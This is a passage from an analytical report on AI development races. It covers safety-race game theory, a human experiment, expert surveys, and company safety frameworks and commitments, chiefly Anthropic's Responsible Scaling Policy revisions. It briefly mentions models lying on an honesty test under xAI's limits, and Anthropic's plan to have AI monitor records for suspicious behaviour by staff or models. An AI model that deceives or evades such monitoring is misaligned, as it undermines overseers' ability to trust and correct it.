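| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when ability matters more to who wins. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the importance of ability (µ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

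The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this surprising and point out that keeping capabilities secret could also make it harder for teams to trust one another. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are to one another, as the second and third rows of the table show.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of each factor's effect. The zeros also depend on the assumption that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Saunders doubts that anyone understands AI systems well enough for that.

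### Why companies don't simply agree to be careful

Both teams in the example would be better off if both took full precautions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe AI development as a collective action problem of this kind, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each expects to do better by defecting. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which still lets companies compete on everything else.

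In a simple version of the two-team race, each team chooses either full safety or a safety level of 0.7. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of ending up with a working AI of its own. If one drops to 0.7, it wins about 75 percent of races and avoids disaster in 70 percent of those, so its chance rises to about 53 percent, while the careful team's falls to about 25 percent. If both drop to 0.7, each has a 35 percent chance. Each team therefore improves its own chance by cutting safety, whatever its rival does.

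Askell and colleagues write the general condition for cooperating as pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d, where p is a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. Their five conditions that make cooperation more likely follow from this: p is high (high trust), a is high (shared upside), b is not too bad (low exposure), c is low (low advantage) and d is low (shared downside).

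In the example, no amount of trust is enough to make a team cooperate, because c is higher than a and d is higher than b. A penalty for cutting safety would change that. If the penalty were 5 percent of the prize, a team would cooperate once it was a little over 70 percent confident that its rival would too. If it were 10 percent, about 7 percent confidence would be enough.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalise drug companies for safety failures. They expect all three to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any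 company or insurer could pay. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules.

Their own remedy includes more openness. This need not contradict the finding that teams are safest when they know least, because the two papers consider different kinds of information. A developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but evidence that the rival is keeping up its precautions gives it a reason to keep up its own. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) also recommended greater transparency, along with communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration and incentives to meet standards. Developers can't easily provide evidence of their precautions without revealing capabilities, since safety test results usually show what a model can do.

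The two-by-two game leaves out much of what makes real cooperation difficult. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can invest in safety to varying degrees, that a company may spend too little without realising it, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its commitments. Anthropic has since cited the collective action problem as a reason for changing its safety policy.

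### What people do when they play the race

The models assume that teams calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid pairs of people recruited online to play companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that also earned more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

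A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group half of whose moves were unsafe had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices, from the second round onwards, by 338 people in 172 pairs.

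Players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. That group differed from the other two by a statistically significant but modest amount, about a third of a standard deviation. Players' choices among gambles in a separate task did not predict how they raced.

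The prize helps explain why people took risks even at 90 percent. Even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win, and the first such move is the most profitable. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player can expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize.

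The rival's last move mattered more than the level of risk. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 to 70 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses. In the regression they had planned, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

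The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In one of the two most detailed models, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The other model, which leaves out what the player did in the first round, gives a smaller effect that is not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures describe play after a round in which both players were safe. If the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders take slightly more risk.

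Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, not companies with boards and regulators. Within those limits, the experiment gives more support to the idea that caution depends on rivals' behaviour than to the idea that the laggard is the main danger.

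### What specialists expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers, a process known as the Delphi method. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

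The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from such a race by 2030 at 16.6 percent on average (95 percent interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, the figure fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any of the 24 risks. This drop may mean the experts think racing is relatively easy to discourage, although Saeri and colleagues note that a risk that starts high also has further to fall.

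Some of the experts explained their ratings. One expected firms to release models they privately knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Another thought a little coordination would help a lot, and suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurer through which they could police one another.

These estimates are opinions, and they come from fewer people than the size of the panel suggests, because experts rated only the risks they knew about and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who specialise in a danger may be more worried about it than others. When the whole panel could name its top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. A catastrophe was defined as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is fairly low. The estimate also overlaps with those for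 dangerous capabilities and weapons, because a race causes harm through unsafe systems.

### Could safety help a company win?

If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, competition could make developers safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it is part of the reason for founding Anthropic, which he runs. When recruits tell him they chose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and offers the Race to the Top as a way to counteract it.

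Armstrong and colleagues left the competitive benefits of safety out of their model. If a team regains a share r of the speed it gives up for safety, because good engineers prefer to work for safer teams, its score becomes c − (1 − r)s. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities then choose a safety level of µ/[2e(1 − r)]. With µ and e at 1, recovering a quarter of the lost speed lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 percent, and recovering half lowers it to zero. Amodei's argument can therefore hold even if teams recover only part of the speed they give up.

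Recruits and customers can reward only the safety practices they can see, and customers have little reason to pay more to protect strangers. A company could become known for well-behaved products while guarding its unreleased models poorly. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He does not count how often rivals changed their practices or measure how much difference the changes made, and his company benefits from the reputation he describes.

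Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this his main objection in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic encourages rivals to copy the racing as well as the example. He thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate", and especially because Amodei agrees that a company can influence others from second place. He likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will get them the job, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

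In the race model, with µ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. To bring it back to 50, the newcomer's example would have to create rewards that let all three teams recover a third of the speed they give up for safety. With smaller rewards, disaster remains more likely than if the newcomer had stayed out. That is a demanding standard for a company that joins the industry to improve it, though a newcomer could also help in ways the model omits, such as publishing safety research that makes precautions easier for everyone.

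Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, so he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that a few companies competing for customers and investors with little restraint is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

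### How much is being first worth?

In the race models, coming first brings a large gain, but Askell and colleagues admit that this assumption may be wrong. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to become clear, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, companies have less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

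In the race model, e can also stand for how much less second place is worth than first. If the runner-up gets 80 percent of what the winner gets, e is 0.2. When capabilities are public, a leader 0.1 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.1 if the winner takes everything. Narrowing the gap between first and second prize therefore makes the race safer, but a very close race is still unsafe, because a leader only 0.01 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.05.

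AI development may also have no finishing line. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. They would still want to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small. Competing repeatedly also makes cooperation easier, because a company that cuts corners today can expect its rivals to respond tomorrow. This incentive to cooperate weakens if progress is so fast that a company can turn a short lead into a decisive one. The value of being first therefore depends partly on whether recursive self-improvement would let the leader keep widening its lead.

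Companies and governments act on what they believe they would gain by winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. In the model, a large advantage for the winner does more than any other factor to narrow the conditions in which an agreement makes sense for both. The newspaper notes that President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to assuming that this advantage is as large as it can be.

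Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead in AI would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He doubts that a marginally better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, but he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. A developer that believes the prize is large will cut its precautions just as far whether or not that belief is correct, which is why Askell and colleagues include correcting mistaken beliefs about the race among their remedies.

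## What have AI companies promised?

A company that expects its rivals to be careful has less reason to cut corners, so a believable public promise could make everyone safer. Most leading developers have put such promises in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and can still rewrite them, although some laws now require large developers to have one.

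### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers.

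Anthropic started with a quick check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Such a model then went through full tests, and staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it, upgrade the safeguards, test them, and check whether the model already needed the next level.

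This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive test counts against the model. Anthropic applied this standard in May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

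Anthropic was less definite about what it would do if a model needed safeguards it didn't have yet. It promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. But it also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which many readers took as a promise to pause.

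### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic always kept an exemption for dangerous rivals. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2, in October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

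Other revisions made the rules easier to meet. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from one of the few employees able to steal a model. Each change had a plausible reason, but a company that writes its own standard can always change it instead of meeting it.

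Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. The ninth and latestver­sion, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to stop its models from helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, even with the backing of a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

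Anthropic's own plan for such models is more modest. It will pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of critical development work, and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also test its models' alignment and try to find ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

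Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report estimates how much of each risk remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also covers some models that only the company's staff use, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and how to act on it.

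A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding but grades publicly. One was to become as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on October 6, nearly three months early.

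Anthropic has replaced much of its burden of proof with a requirement to weigh risks and benefits and explain its reasoning in public. The effect showed within nine months, when the company reached its threshold for automated AI research.

That threshold can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. The acceleration must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

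*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on November 10 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The closest equivalent in version 2.2, a "dramatic acceleration" in scaling, would have required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Version 3.4 only recommends that level of security to the industry. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models.

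### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 still contains three promises to delay, but each applies only if rivals meet a stated condition. In two of them, the condition concerns "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
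| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

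The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leader in the race model, which can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

The second commitment lapses if even one relevant competitor is careless. It also requires strong evidence about companies that keep much of their safety work secret, so doubt about a rival tends to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Under the old tests, doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards. The company says it will use its best judgement where the evidence is unclear and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in other cases too, but it was always free to be more cautious than its policy required.

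Anthropic can also justify going ahead by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk that its own models add to what other available models already pose. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together these models create a 2 percent chance each year of a mass-casualty attack. An attacker needs only one of them, so withdrawing a single model might lower the chance to 1.9 percent. Each company could then truthfully say that its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, even though withdrawing all five models would remove the whole 2 percent.

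The policy has some protection against this. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

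This is a real check because the Trust can refuse. But the policy doesn't define a "major role", and the people who want to go ahead will probably be the first to decide whether marginal risk plays one. The board could also remove the approval requirement, since it must consult the Trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong enough to persuade anyone else that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation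 RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and says that achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the collective action reasoning of the race models, with the added claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front than without it, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

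Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, defends it more strongly than the company does. He helped the non-profit evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, because doing so took work from many departments with other priorities.

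The next level had the opposite effect, in his account. It would have required protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to achieve that without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally drastic. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the threshold was far off. He also thinks rigid rules encourage people to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose. The company's official explanation treats the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, but he doesn't, and he doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would influence others. Because the evidence is so unclear, he expects most people would see such a pause as a false alarm.

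Anthropic has been criticised for going back on statements that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company "importantly broke promises" and made future agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change instead of quietly ignoring its rules later, and he doesn't believe it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that having a good reason to break a promise doesn't undo the harm of breaking it.

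One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied to another critic that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favour of such policies, listed among the benefits of Anthropic's policy that it made a pause more likely if protections weren't ready in time.

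The wording supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, but the policy's exemption applied when a rival was crossing a threshold without proper safeguards. When explaining version 3, Anthropic wrote that a situation in which it paused while others rushed ahead "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem. As Williams and Freund put it, the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals didn't match them, and now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

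Williams and Freund see three options for Anthropic if it couldn't meet the standard in its old promise: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exemption, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. Using the exemption would have given the company a reason to understate its marginal risk, and a threshold that triggers a pause gives it a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. They think being open about the change, together with the new reports, makes up for much of what was lost by dropping the promise.

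They also point out that the company could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain capability level. A pause would also have been a convincing warning because it would have required a sacrifice, whereas a report concluding that the risk is too high would not be convincing if the company went ahead anyway. They worry more that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

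### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a separate document on its legal duties. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

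OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is weakest at its upper threshold, Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to models at that level. Until it did, its rule was to halt further development of such a model. This became a practical issue in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

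OpenAI also allows itself an exemption when rivals take risks. It wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", a sentence that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. This condition is less strict than it sounds because it is in effect a test of marginal risk. Once attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, weaker safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model may add little risk, and OpenAI would judge how much. The exemption is closer to Anthropic's old one than to version 3, because OpenAI starts from the full safeguards and can loosen them only after a rival's release.

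Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before general release. The September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

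Google DeepMind's commitments depend on rivals more broadly than OpenAI's do. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This condition can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Google DeepMind's position in 2025 was therefore much like the one critics attacked Anthropic for a year later, but unlike Anthropic, it had never given the impression that its promise was unconditional.

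### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta and xAI both published frameworks in 2025. Meta's, from February, has the plainest written rule: the company will stop developing a model in its highest risk category, and won't release one in the category below, until safeguards reduce the risk. But a model falls in the highest category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model would arguably not qualify if a competitor's could already do the same. Other companies make an exception for marginal risk, whereas Meta's threshold depends on it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists.

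xAI's August 2025 framework has unusually precise limits. One required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about weapons. Another required it to lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than they can check whether an argument is "strong", but a precise limit can still be a lax one, as the second shows.

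Williams and Freund count a dozen companies with frameworks, none of them Chinese. At the end of 2025, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a comparable policy. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published a risk management framework that year with the consultancy Concordia AI, but the framework does not bind either company. This gap matters because Anthropic's second commitment requires strong safety measures from every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model.

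### Joint promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

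The Seoul sentence sets a strict limit of the kind described earlier, with no exception for careless rivals. But each company sets its own limit, can change it, and judges whether it has crossed it. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.4 lets the company continue when risk across the industry is high, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul sentence unless Anthropic defines "intolerable" by comparison with other developers.

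The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. It provides for four layers of control but sets no penalties for companies that break it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic responded to the accord by remarking that "you can't do safety from second place". Version 3 rests on the same reasoning, which every company in the race can use.

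A joint promise works by raising each company's confidence that the others will cooperate. Without penalties, that confidence depends on reputation, and Anthropic's rewrite showed that a company can withdraw a prominent safety promise and survive the criticism. Penalties would have to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the promise.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would still have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said what level of capability would lead it to stop development.

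The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 also covers conduct and research. It gave its best overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, a C to Google DeepMind, and lower grades to the other companies. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and other assessors might weight the criteria differently, but the two ratings agree on which companies lead and how far they fall short.

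Both ratings came before version 3. Outside assessments from 2026 examine Anthropic alone, in more detail, and show how much its new approach depends on disclosure. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. It also requires one when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, though that review may be private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

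METR tried out such a review on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Zinner, Anthropic had written that AI progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2, the level that counts towards its threshold. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

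The review made public a number that Anthropic had left out. But METR could not share the company's forecasts for future models, which Anthropic had redacted to avoid helping other developers. Those forecasts became more important in November, when Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models to conclude that it had met the threshold.

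## Have companies held back when it cost them?

Several leading companies held models back in 2026, mostly for days or weeks, and outsiders could rarely check what the companies had given up. Judging each case requires knowing what the company held back, for how long, what it gave up by doing so, and whether anyone outside could verify it. The length of the restraint is hard to establish because every developer spends some time testing a finished model, and only the time beyond that counts.

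| Case | What the company held back | How long | Likely cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Publication of the weights | About three weeks | Small, since the model was free | Both the planned and the actual date |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | Two months in public, four by Anthropic's count | Part of a lead of several months | Who could use it, but not when it was ready |
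| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some work, longer for the rest | Research delays and extra computing | Very little |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 11 days of some research | A software flaw found during the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | General release | A successor came out in mid-November | Perhaps two to six weeks of sales | That the model never went on sale |
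| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Unknown until that model would have gone on sale | A statement in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Small | Nothing so far |

### Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a working chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it might make false or offensive statements. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had developed the underlying technology, but Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it was caught "flat-footed" when the race began. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard,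 the following month.

Anthropic also had a chance to launch first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company chose to release later because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

Two companies were cautious, but a third started the race anyway. Google stayed cautious until a rival made caution expensive, as the race models would predict. But Google also had a profitable search business that a chatbot could damage, so keeping LaMDA private may not have seemed like much of a sacrifice in 2021.

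### A release date that everyone knew

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model in years, about a week before it was due. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and that the weights couldn't be recalled once they were out, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI released the model on August 5, along with a study in which its researchers had trained it to be as dangerous as they could.

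This is close to the textbook case for waiting, since the release was irreversible and OpenAI used the extra time for a test that could have changed its decision. Outsiders could also measure the delay because OpenAI had announced its plans. But the delay cost OpenAI little because the model was free to download, and safety may not have been the only reason for it. The vice-president in charge of the model said the team wanted one it would be proud of in every respect, and OpenAI had already postponed the release once, in June, after what Altman called an unexpected research result.

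### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. In April 2026 the company released it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Amodei puts the delay at four months. The software blog techtrenches.dev, which is sceptical of Anthropic, gives the dates as February to June and quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

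Anyone could see from April that most customers had no access to the model, but outsiders couldn't tell when it was ready, or how much of the time from February to April was spent on tests that any launch would need. The public evidence therefore supports about two months of restraint, and Anthropic's own evidence supports up to four.

Delaying a model's general release by even a few weeks can be expensive for a company at the frontier. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on access, but his point also applies to limits a company sets itself. If a model would have been ahead of its rivals for six months, a two-month delay loses up to a third of its most profitable period, though sales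 to the selected organisations would reduce the loss.

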